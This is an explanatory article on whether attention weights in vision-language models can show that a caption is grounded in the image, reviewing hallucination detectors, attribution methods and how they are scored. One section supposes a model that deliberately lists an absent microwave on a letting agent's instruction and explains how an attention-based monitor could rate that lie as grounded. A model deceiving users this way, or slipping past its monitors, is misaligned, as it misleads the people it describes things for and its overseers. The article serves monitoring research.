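# Can attention patterns verify that a model's description matches what it processed?

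## What would it mean to check a description by its attention?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Asked to describe a photograph of a kitchen, it may correctly name the oven, the sink and the refrigerator, then add a microwave that isn't there. Researchers call this an object hallucination. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the absent microwave to illustrate an error of habit. Kitchens and microwaves go together so often that the model is likely to mention a microwave whatever the photograph shows.

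People who have only the caption cannot catch the error, and using a second model to compare every caption with its photograph takes extra computation. An attention monitor is meant to check captions with less computation. At each step of writing, a vision-language model computes attention weights, which are numbers showing how much weight that step gives to each part of the photograph, the user's request and the words already written. The monitor uses those weights to calculate a warning score. Los Alamos National Laboratory has built one such monitor. According to the laboratory's account in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Seeing Or Guessing?* (2026), the score indicates how strongly the model relied on its own earlier words, and a score near zero means a low risk of hallucination. That account treats attention weights as a measure of reliance, but the way they are calculated does not guarantee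 that they measure it.

### From a photograph to a sentence

LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has the usual design. The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). An image encoder turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small adapter network converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. Each converted vector is an image token (a token is a unit of input or output, such as a word or part of a word). Other models use far fewer image tokens. MiniGPT-4 uses 32, according to *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). None of the 32 corresponds to a fixed patch, so an attention weight on one of them does not identify a place in the photograph.

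The language model receives its standing instructions, the image tokens and the user's request as one sequence. It passes the sequence through a series of layers, 32 in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and at each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the hidden state. It uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then chooses a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. By the time it reaches "microwave", the sequence contains both the photograph and the caption prefix, which is the text written so far ("a kitchen with an oven, a sink, a refrigerator and a"). Either the photograph or the prefix can make "microwave" likely.

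Information passes from one token to another through attention, the mechanism at the core of the transformer architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a query vector q. For every token j up to and including the current one, it computes a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. The attention weight on token j is

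$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the number of entries in a key vector. This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1, so a head can give more weight to one token only by giving less to the others.

Suppose a head with d = 4 is at the step that produces "microwave", and for simplicity the sequence holds only three tokens: a patch of bare counter, a patch of tiled wall and the word "refrigerator". If the products of query and key are 4, 2 and 0, dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67 for the counter, 0.24 for the wall and 0.09 for "refrigerator". A heat map of this head would highlight the counter most strongly.

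The head then passes on the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose, for simplicity, that each value is a single number: 0.1 for the counter, 2 for the wall and 1 for "refrigerator". The counter contributes 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.07. The wall contributes about 0.49 and "refrigerator" 0.09. The counter therefore contributes the least, even though it has two thirds of the weight. Every head in every layer produces its own weights this way, and further layers transform the result before the model outputs a word.

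### Attended, influenced, supports

The idea of checking a description by its attention conflates three claims about a region of the photograph. The first is that the model attended to the region, which the attention weights show directly. The second is that the region influenced the word, meaning that the output would have been different, or at least less probable, if the region had been different. To test this, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by masking the region and generating the caption again (an ablation). The third is that the region supports the word, meaning that there really is a microwave in that part of the picture. The model's internals do not settle this, because it depends on what the photograph shows and what the word means.

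Some published work treats attention weights as evidence of what influenced a model's output. Jiang and colleagues add up the weights that a new word gives to all image tokens and interpret a higher total as "a greater contribution from image tokens". *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) also uses attention as a proxy for grounding, but warns that the weights may not faithfully explain what a model does. Researchers have disputed this point since 2019.

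The kitchen example shows how a model can attend to part of an image without that part influencing the word it writes. Wang and colleagues averaged the attention weights from a hallucinated word to each image token in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They masked the patches of the photograph that matched the highest averages, then had the model write again. In cases like the microwave, the word came back and the attention moved to other patches. Wang and colleagues describe this attention as a learned routine in which the model attends to some part of the image before it names an object, while the choice of word comes from elsewhere. The experiment shows only that the masked patches were not necessary for the word. They may still have made it somewhat more probable, which could be tested by comparing the word's probability before and after masking.

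Some image tokens receive heavy attention at nearly every step but have little effect on the output. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that these tokens were mostly in the background of photographs, and in the same places regardless of which word the model was processing. Blocking the text tokens from attending to them left performance almost unchanged, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens hurt it considerably. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that these attention sinks have unusually small value vectors, like the bare counter in the three-token example.

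A region of an image can influence a word without supporting it. For example, a model might attend to a kitchen cupboard's dark glass door and write "microwave", then no longer write the word when someone masks the door. The door influenced the word, but there is no microwave. Wang and colleagues found real cases, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that led to "bowl". Among the hallucinations in 500 images, errors that disappeared under masking outnumbered those that persisted by about two to one. An ideal measure of influence would therefore correctly classify most of these errors as image-based.

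The image can also support a word that the model produced without using the image. If there is a real microwave on the counter and the model writes "microwave" out of the same habit as before, the caption is true, but it would have been the same without the microwave. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the model the finished caption with a blank grey image and check whether it still predicts the same word at the same place. They use this test to sort hallucinations by origin, but it could also be used on correct words to detect this habit.

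### Grounded, hallucinated and deceptive descriptions

A statement about the photograph is grounded if the photograph supports it and the model produced it because of the photograph. In the kitchen caption, "oven" is grounded if the photograph shows an oven and the model used the word because of that oven. If the model only guessed the microwave correctly, "microwave" is true but not grounded, because the word didn't depend on the microwave in the photograph.

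A hallucination is a statement that the input does not support. The term does not imply intent. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides object hallucinations into objects that are definitely absent or incorrect and objects whose presence can't be verified from the image. Describing a microwave on a counter that is visibly empty is the first kind, and describing one behind a closed cupboard door is the second.

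A description is deceptive when the model states something false while representing the truth internally. For example, a letting agent might instruct the model to present every flat as fully equipped. The model's hidden states encode an empty counter, but its caption lists a microwave. The wording of this caption is identical to that of the hallucinated one.

A naive monitor would assume that each kind has a distinct attention pattern. On that assumption, for a grounded "oven", a large share of the weight would fall on the image tokens, concentrated on the oven. For a hallucinated "microwave", little weight would fall on the image and much on the caption prefix, or else the weight would be scattered over patches unrelated to microwaves. The expected pattern for the deceptive "microwave" is much less clear. The model might attend heavily to the agent's instruction. It might equally attend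 heavily to the empty counter, since it has to process the counter to represent that nothing stands there. In that case, a monitor that only adds up the weight on the image would rate the lie as well grounded.

If a model mentions a microwave without getting the word from the photograph, and the photograph happens to show one, a monitor that works as intended should still flag the word. The usual way of scoring monitors would count that flag as a mistake because the description is correct.

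### How researchers score a detector

To score a detector, researchers need a large number of words that they already know to be correct or hallucinated. Most take the labels from CHAIR, a metric that Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It builds on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which human annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds and for which people also wrote captions. CHAIR splits a generated caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words to the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. Compounds get special treatment, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object word is correct if its kind appears among the outlined objects or in the human captions for that photograph. Otherwise it is hallucinated. The metric then reports

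$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

along with the share of sentences that contain at least one hallucinated object. The kitchen caption names four objects and one is absent, so its CHAIR_i is 0.25. Scoring a detector requires only the labels of the individual words.

Those labels contain errors because string matching ignores context. In examples from Chen and colleagues, "orange" as a colour counts as a missing fruit, and a remark that an empty park would be pleasant for people counts as hallucinated people. They also note that CHAIR detects no error when a caption puts one person on the left and another on the right but only the one on the left exists. Chen and colleagues had a language model remove words that did not refer to objects in the picture. This removed 10 to 15% of the object words for three of their six models, though the comparison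 between detectors stayed much the same. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) adds that such matching misses errors of attribute and relation altogether, so a white oven described as black counts as correct.

The annotations have gaps too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate 5,000 COCO validation images, which raised the object count by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. The 40% overstates the effect on CHAIR, which checks only whether a kind of object is present, so labeling one more person in a crowd doesn't change the score. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked whether objects were present in 500 COCO images. Of the labels that implied an object was absent, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. When the objects labeled absent were chosen at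 random, 0.3% of the labels were wrong, but for objects that often appear alongside what is in the picture, 2.2% were wrong and another 7.3% were ambiguous. Captioning models tend to name objects of this second kind, and sometimes a model names one because it is there, so the share of wrong labels among words counted as hallucinations is probably higher than these figures.

CHAIR also tests only whether the photograph supports the words. It marks a microwave as correct even if the model mentioned it by a lucky guess, and it gives the same label to a microwave mentioned out of habit and one mentioned to deceive. A detector that scores well against CHAIR has therefore predicted whether words are true of the photograph, but it may not have measured what the model used.

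A detector scores each object word and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated word scores above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. If "microwave" is hallucinated and scores 0.8, while the correct words "oven", "sink" and "refrigerator" score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, it outranks two of the three correct words, so the AUROC is 67%. The other common measure, AUPRC, summarises the share of alarms that are right across thresholds. Catching "microwave" means flagging "oven" as well, so half the alarms are right. On a large set of words, guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the hallucination rate.

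AUROC and AUPRC can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Chen and colleagues tested a simple detector that uses only how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. On LLaVA-1.5-13B it reached an AUROC of 74% and an AUPRC of 45%, where guessing would have given 50% and 23%. AUPRC also depends on which class counts as positive. Jiang and colleagues report an average precision (equivalent to AUPRC) of up to 88% for their attention score, but they treat correct words as positives. Their data held 4,397 correct and 1,842 hallucinated words, so guessing would have scored about 70%.

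### Why the hallucination rate matters

A user of the monitor most needs to know the chance that a particular alarm is right. Neither measure gives this, because it also depends on how common hallucinations are. For example, a detector run on 1,000 object words might catch 80% of the hallucinated words and wrongly flag 25% of the correct ones.

| | 20% hallucinated | 2% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
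| Hallucinated words | 200 | 20 |
| Hallucinated words flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Correct words flagged | 200 | 245 |
| All alarms | 360 | 261 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 44% | 6% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in both columns. The 20% column resembles the conditions in which researchers test, since the six models of Chen and colleagues hallucinated between 15 and 26% of the object words in their COCO captions. In the other column, the model makes a tenth as many mistakes, and only about one alarm in sixteen points to a real error. For half the alarms to be right at that lower error rate, a detector that still caught 80% of the errors could flag no more than about 1.6% of correct words.

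An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if it triggers a quick second check, such as masking a region of the image and generating the caption again. But it is a poor basis for accusing a model of deception. If one object word in a thousand were deceptive, and the detector caught deceptive words as well as it catches hallucinated ones, about one alarm in 300 would be for a deceptive word.

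## Do attention weights show what a model used?

An attention monitor depends on the assumption that the tokens with the most weight are the ones that influenced the output. Researchers tested this assumption on text models in 2019 and disagreed about the result. Those models were much simpler than vision-language models, but the same objections apply to both.

### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify film reviews and news articles, detect diabetes from hospital discharge notes, or answer questions about a text. Most of their results concern LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word and update a hidden state at each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum.

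Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared attention with the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a very small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out, which gives the change after deleting the word. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention scored 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about baseball and hockey, it scored at most 0.14. The gradient and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than with attention on nearly every dataset, even though their rankings also include unimportant words, whose order is mostly noise and may lower the scores.

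Jain and Wallace also argued that different weights should lead to a different prediction. In one scathing film review, the trained model put much of its weight on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted score, which runs from 0 to 1, by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. For this review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. Notes from diabetic patients were an exception, probably because a few words in them determine the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

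Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the items with the largest attention weights mattered to the layers after the attention layer. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and reran the final step of the classifier. This usually changed the output more than removing a random item did, but in 84 to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted category. They then removed items one by one until the category changed, in order of either attention weight or gradient, largest first. In every model whose hidden states mix information from neighbouring words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

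Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with the same parameters for every text, but Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A film review has about 180 words, and their weights all feed into a single number, so the same result can come from many combinations of weights.

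To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words, with some success. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's accuracy although its attention differed by 0.62 out of a maximum of 0.69. They also fixed the weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights therefore carried information about which words mattered.

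"Attention is not not Explanation" found that attention contributes very little to performance on some datasets. Forcing the model to weight every word equally lowered its F1 score on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the attention weights on such a dataset therefore proves nothing about attention in general.

The disagreement was partly about the word "explanation". An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and faithful if it reflects what determined the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that a second plausible explanation doesn't refute the first. That defence is of little use for monitoring, which requires faithful explanations. For example, if a model hallucinates a microwave in a kitchen, a heat map highlighting the counter would look plausible and could make the false description more convincing.

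### Why weight and influence come apart

These experiments used small classifiers with one or two attention layers and, usually, only a few possible answers. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and its attention weights can differ from influence for several reasons.

A token's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. The bare counter in the three-token example had the largest weight but contributed the least, because its value was small. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured both factors in BERT, a transformer that processes text. BERT gives a lot of weight to the markers that separate two passages, but their vectors are short. Among these markers, larger weights went with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), while among ordinary words there was almost no relation (−0.06).

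This helps to explain attention sinks. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. If it goes to a token with a short vector, it adds almost nothing to the output. A monitor that adds up the weight on all image tokens counts the weight on any sinks among them as use of the photograph.

Another reason is that the layers mix tokens. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "refrigerator" may already contain information from the photograph. A head that attends to "refrigerator" can then use the image without attending to any image token. Older experiments show this effect. When Serrano and Smith removed the part of the model that mixes neighbouring words, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found in *Staying True to Your Word* that in ordinary LSTM classifiers, almost any single hidden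 state could lead to the same prediction as the whole text. In a preliminary test on film reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in a model with one layer and by only 1.4 points in a model with three.

Blocking attention can show whether the image influenced a word directly or through earlier tokens. Suppose a researcher keeps the kitchen caption fixed and blocks attention to the image tokens only at the step that produces "microwave". The earlier tokens still contain any information they took from the image. Blocking the image tokens at every step removes that information too. If "microwave" remains likely under the first block but not the second, the image influenced it through earlier tokens. If it remains likely under both, the model can predict it from the text alone. The blank grey image that Chen and colleagues used is similar to the second block. A monitor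 that reads only the current step's weights can detect only the direct influence.

A head can also produce exactly the same output from different weights. In the three-token kitchen example, the weights were 0.67 for the counter, 0.24 for the wall and 0.09 for "refrigerator", and the values were 0.1, 2 and 1. The head's output was 0.067 + 0.48 + 0.09 = 0.637. Weights of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47 give 0.047 + 0.12 + 0.47, which is also 0.637. The heat map would now show "refrigerator" as bright as the counter, but the later layers would receive the same number. Such weights are called non-identifiable, because the output does not determine them.

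Different sets of attention weights can give the same output whenever the number of tokens a head weighs exceeds the number of entries in its value vectors by more than one. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens and value vectors with 128 entries, so for each head, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the model's queries and keys might never produce those other weights.

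Finally, attention weights are always positive, even when an input counts against the model's answer. In the kitchen, a head might give a large weight to the bare counter and pass on information that makes "microwave" less likely. On a heat map, this would look the same as evidence for a microwave. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) checked how often this happens. They removed the input with the largest weight and measured whether the model became less confident in its answer, as it should if that input had supported the answer. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, the model became more confident in 40% of cases, which means the most heavily weighted part of the image had been suppressing the answer.

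### From weights to estimates of influence

The simplest repair is norm-weighted attention, which Kobayashi and colleagues proposed. It replaces the weight with the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

$$\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here x_j is the hidden state of token j, and f turns it into a value vector and applies the head's output matrix. In a German-to-English translation model, this measure matched source words to their translations more accurately than the raw weights did. It also discounts attention sinks with short vectors. It doesn't trace information that earlier layers have mixed, and it cannot detect suppression because a length is never negative. In two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested on questions about images, both raw and norm-weighted attention got the direction of an input's effect wrong in about 40% of cases.

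Attention rollout addresses the mixing. It averages the weights over all heads in a layer to get a matrix A, whose rows show how each token distributes its weight. Each layer adds the result of attention to the hidden state that was already there, so rollout averages A with the identity matrix I, which represents the part a token keeps. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers:

$$R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$$

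For example, suppose the photograph is a single token in a two-layer model. In both layers, the current position gives 0.1 of its attention to the image, 0.6 to "refrigerator" and 0.3 to itself, while "refrigerator" gives 0.8 to the image and 0.2 to itself. Rollout averages these weights with the identity matrix, so the current position has 0.05 on the image, 0.30 on "refrigerator" and 0.65 on itself, and "refrigerator" has 0.40 on the image. The image's total share is 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.05, or about 0.20. This is twice the raw weight, and more than half of it passed through "refrigerator". But rollout weights all heads equally, leaves out the value vectors, and can't represent suppression because it has no negative numbers.

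Gradients can supply the missing sign. The method calculates how the score of the word the model produced would change if an attention weight were slightly larger, then multiplies this gradient by the weight. The product is positive if the attention promotes the word and negative if it suppresses it. On VQA 2.0, Liu and colleagues found that this reduced the share of cases with the wrong direction from 40% to 6%. Both the sign and the size of the gradient mattered, since the share was 27% with only the sign and 25% with only the size. The error rate of nearly every method also rose as the researchers added layers to their text classifiers, so the 6% may not hold for a much deeper model.

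Relevance maps combine gradients with the idea behind rollout. A common version multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive products, averages them over the heads and carries the result from layer to layer. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) applied these maps to InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*. The image contributed a smaller share of the relevance for hallucinated objects than for real ones. Hallucinated objects also tended to come later in the description, where the image's share is lower anyway, so position may explain part of the difference.

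Relevance maps do not remove every artefact. When Fazli and colleagues asked InstructBLIP to describe a completely black image, fewer than 10% of the image tokens held more than half of the total image-token relevance. A bright spot on a relevance map can therefore reflect a bias in the model rather than the content of that part of the image.

*Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares raw attention weights in Qwen2-VL-7B with the product of weight and gradient. In one example, the model describes a room, and "wallpaper" is correct but "blue" is hallucinated. The raw attention maps for the two words look very similar. The weight-gradient products show that the earlier words of the description influence "wallpaper" strongly and "blue" hardly at all.

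This is a problem for a monitor that treats heavy reliance on the caption prefix as a warning sign, because the monitor would give "blue" a low score. The result is compatible with Fazli and colleagues' result if hallucinated words depend more on the instructions or the user's request, which neither team counts as image or earlier output. However, Zhang and colleagues drop the sign of the product, so their maps don't show whether an earlier word promoted or suppressed "blue".

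Both teams also changed the attention weights while the model was writing. Fazli and colleagues increased attention to the image when the model's next-word prediction was uncertain, and Zhang and colleagues increased attention to the most recent words. Both changes reduced hallucinations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues' change lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 48.0% to 38.4%. These results show that attention weights affect what a model writes. But because increasing attention to either the image or the text helped, we can't tell from the improvement which of the two the model had been using too little.

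### Fitting attention to ablation

The methods so far apply a fixed formula to the weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn from ablations which heads to trust. They worked with text models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 2,000 training examples, they hid a random half or so of the source tokens, measured how the probability of the model's response changed, and repeated this 32 times. They then fitted one coefficient for each head so that the weighted sum of attention best predicted the measured changes:

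$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h} \, a_{l,h}(s)$$

Here a is the attention that head h in layer l gives to source s, and θ is the head's coefficient. Fitting the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response then needs no further ablations.

A report on an American football game illustrates why the heads need different coefficients. Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, had to find a kicker's shortest field goal and listed distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attended to exactly these numbers in the report, while two others attended to unrelated words. Averaging all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, but the learned combination picked out the relevant words. The combination's results were close to those of running many separate ablations for each response, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention performed poorly.

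Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the method to images. They tested four vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering, on problems involving mathematics, science, documents, code and general images. They grouped the image tokens into regions that look alike, such as an object or a block of text. To ablate a region, they set its attention weights to zero in every layer and head, for all later tokens. The effect of region k on a piece of text y is the drop in log-probability:

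$$\Delta_k = \log p(y \mid \text{image}) - \log p(y \mid \text{image without region } k)$$

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, the log probability drops by 0.69. The table compares six methods' predictions with these measured effects and gives the range of averages across the four models. Rank agreement is the correlation between the predicted and measured order of effects. The second-to-last column gives the drop after masking the five regions that a method rates highest.

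| Method | Rank agreement | Drop after masking top five | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attention, averaged over heads | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
| Gradient of the input | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.5–3.1 |
| Relevance propagated through layers | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
| Activation maps | 0.67–0.69 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.7–2.1 |
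| Attention with learned head coefficients | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

Random scores reach an agreement of 0.3 rather than 0, probably because the test masks several regions at once and adds up their scores. Positive scores then predict a larger effect when more regions are masked, which is usually correct. Averaged attention is only about 0.1 above this baseline, while the learned combination is about 0.4 above it. The learned combination also does better at identifying regions that affect the text's probability. Masking the five regions it rates highest leaves about 37% of the original probability, compared with about 70 to 75% for the five that averaged attention rates highest.

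The weights therefore contain much more information about influence than their average does. The comparison left out norm-weighted attention and rollout, and it used problem solving, not photo captions.

Ablation is also an imperfect measure of what a model used. If a photograph shows two ovens, masking either one alone may leave the model just as likely to say "oven", so neither would appear to have any influence. The image encoder also mixes information across patches before the language model receives them, so masking the tokens at an oven's position may not remove all information about it.

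### When attention is usable evidence

Attention is more reliable for ruling out influence than for establishing it, because information passes from the image tokens to the text only through attention. If the vectors that all heads add from the image were close to zero, in every layer and for every text token so far, the photograph could hardly have influenced the word. Low weight at the current step is not enough to rule out influence, because image information can also reach the word through earlier tokens.

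A monitor's designers can treat a high weight as evidence of influence only if they have compared the monitor's scores with ablations on the same model and similar material. Kang and colleagues' coefficients lost accuracy when the material changed. Coefficients fitted to mathematics problems reached a rank agreement of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for those fitted to documents. Fitting them to a mixture of all five kinds of problem raised the agreement on documents to 0.74, so varied training material can largely prevent this loss.

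Attention weights are also more likely to show what a model used when the evidence is in one place and the hidden states stay close to their own tokens. The diabetes notes met the first condition. Tutek and Šnajder created the second by training their classifiers to keep each hidden state similar to the word it came from. On film reviews, shuffling the weights then lowered F1 by 43 points, compared with 13 before, so the predictions depended much more on where the attention went. The unshuffled score fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. An existing vision-language model hasn't had this training, so its designers would have to test whether an image token still represents its own patch.

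The comparison with ablations also has to include the model's mistakes, because a hallucination monitor has to work on them. Kang and colleagues fitted their coefficients only to examples with a correct final answer. When a model's reasoning led to a wrong answer, the agreement between predicted and measured effects began to fall about a fifth of the way through the reasoning. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the estimated influence during hallucinations stayed concentrated on a single wrong object, whereas in other errors it moved from region to region. If masking those regions confirms this, a monitor that checks only for scattered attention would miss these hallucinations.

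## How do detectors turn attention to an image into a warning?

Most attention detectors start from a hypothesis about what attention looks like when a model invents an object. The model might attend too little to the photograph, rely too heavily on its own earlier words, or scatter its attention over unrelated parts of the image. Some newer detectors instead learn the warning pattern from labelled examples. Researchers have tested nearly all of these detectors on object words in captions of everyday photographs. The results therefore show how well a detector separates real objects from accidentally invented ones, and none of them involve deception.

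### How much attention goes to the image

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a word is more likely to be wrong if little visual information reached it. For each head h in layer ℓ, they add up the attention weights on all n image tokens and call the sum the Visual Attention Ratio:

$$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

Their detector, the Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR), averages this ratio over the H heads of a layer and adds up the averages for a range of layers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the range is layers 5 to 18:

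$$\text{SVAR}_{5\text{-}18} = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The range has 14 layers, so the score lies between 0 and 14. A low score is the warning.

Jiang and colleagues chose the layers using the logit lens, which translates intermediate hidden states into words through the model's own output layer. In layers 5 to 18, object words attended strongly to the image tokens, but the logit lens translated most of those tokens into words unrelated to their patches. In layers 19 to 26, the translations matched the patches. Jiang and colleagues concluded that visual information passes to the object word in the earlier layers and that the model interprets it in the later ones. They chose different ranges for other models and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective.

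In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 2,000 COCO photographs, real objects had a mean score of 1.70 and hallucinated objects 1.25. Dividing these scores by 14 gives the average share of each layer's attention that went to the image, about 12% for real objects and about 9% for hallucinated ones. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.5 (calculated from the reported significance test), so the groups overlap considerably. The AUROC was about 74%.

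The score may work less well on a model that attends strongly to the image in nearly all layers. Jiang and colleagues give Shikra, another seven-billion-parameter model, as an example. About half of its attention in each of the selected layers went to the image, whether the object was real or not. The mean scores were 5.86 for real objects and 5.43 for the others, almost as far apart as in LLaVA, but the scores varied more within each group. The AUROC was 68%, slightly below the 70% achieved by a method that searches the logit-lens translations of the image tokens for the object word.

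The choice of layers matters even within one model. Wang and colleagues found that layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the image similar amounts of attention for real and hallucinated objects.

### How much attention goes to earlier words

The Los Alamos monitor uses the attention that a word gives to the caption prefix. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, call this the Prelim Attention Score, "prelim" being their term for the tokens of the prefix. They average over the heads of a single layer:

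$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} \alpha_j^{(h)}$$

A high score is the warning. By default they use the model's first layer, which tended to give the best results in their tests.

The kitchen caption shows how the two scores work. Suppose the photograph shows an oven but no microwave, and attention, averaged over heads, is divided into the following made-up shares. Here, "instructions" includes the user's request and the start-of-sequence marker.

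| Word | Layers | Image | Instructions | Caption prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "oven" (real) | First layer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "oven" (real) | Average of layers 5 to 18 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| "microwave" (invented) | First layer | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| "microwave" (invented) | Average of layers 5 to 18 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

SVAR is 14 × 0.12 = 1.68 for "oven" and 14 × 0.09 = 1.26 for "microwave". PAS is the prefix share in the first layer, which is 0.10 for "oven" and 0.30 for "microwave". If the SVAR detector flags words that score below 1.5 and the PAS detector flags words that score above 0.2, both flag only "microwave".

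The scores can also disagree, because they use different layers and the instructions take up part of the attention. If "microwave" gave 0.12 to the image and 0.68 to the instructions in layers 5 to 18, it would have the same SVAR as "oven", but its PAS would still be 0.30.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues hypothesise that a model sometimes switches to a mode in which it infers new objects mostly from its own text. To test this, they measured how much the photograph reduces the model's uncertainty about the next word Y:

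$$H(Y \mid \text{prefix, request}) - H(Y \mid \text{prefix, request, image})$$

H is the entropy, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one next word and grows as it spreads that probability over more words. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues call the difference mutual information, though strictly, mutual information is the average of this difference over many photographs. If the difference is small, the photograph has barely reduced the model's uncertainty about the next word, and the word is more likely to be a hallucination.

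The first term requires a prediction that doesn't depend on the photograph. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues approximate it by giving the model the same prefix with other photographs and averaging its predictions. They use one photograph for each kind of object in the dataset, so checking a word in a COCO caption takes 80 extra runs of the model. PAS is meant as a substitute that needs no extra runs.

The entropy difference can miss a strong influence. Suppose the model gives "microwave" a probability of 90% and "toaster" 10% without the photograph, and the reverse with it. The photograph has determined the word, but the entropy is the same in both cases, so the difference is zero and "toaster" looks like a hallucination. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the change in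 the chosen word's score before the softmax. The average AUROC was 74.5% for the entropy difference, 80.2% for the KL divergence, 82.2% for the change in the word's score and 85.0% for PAS.

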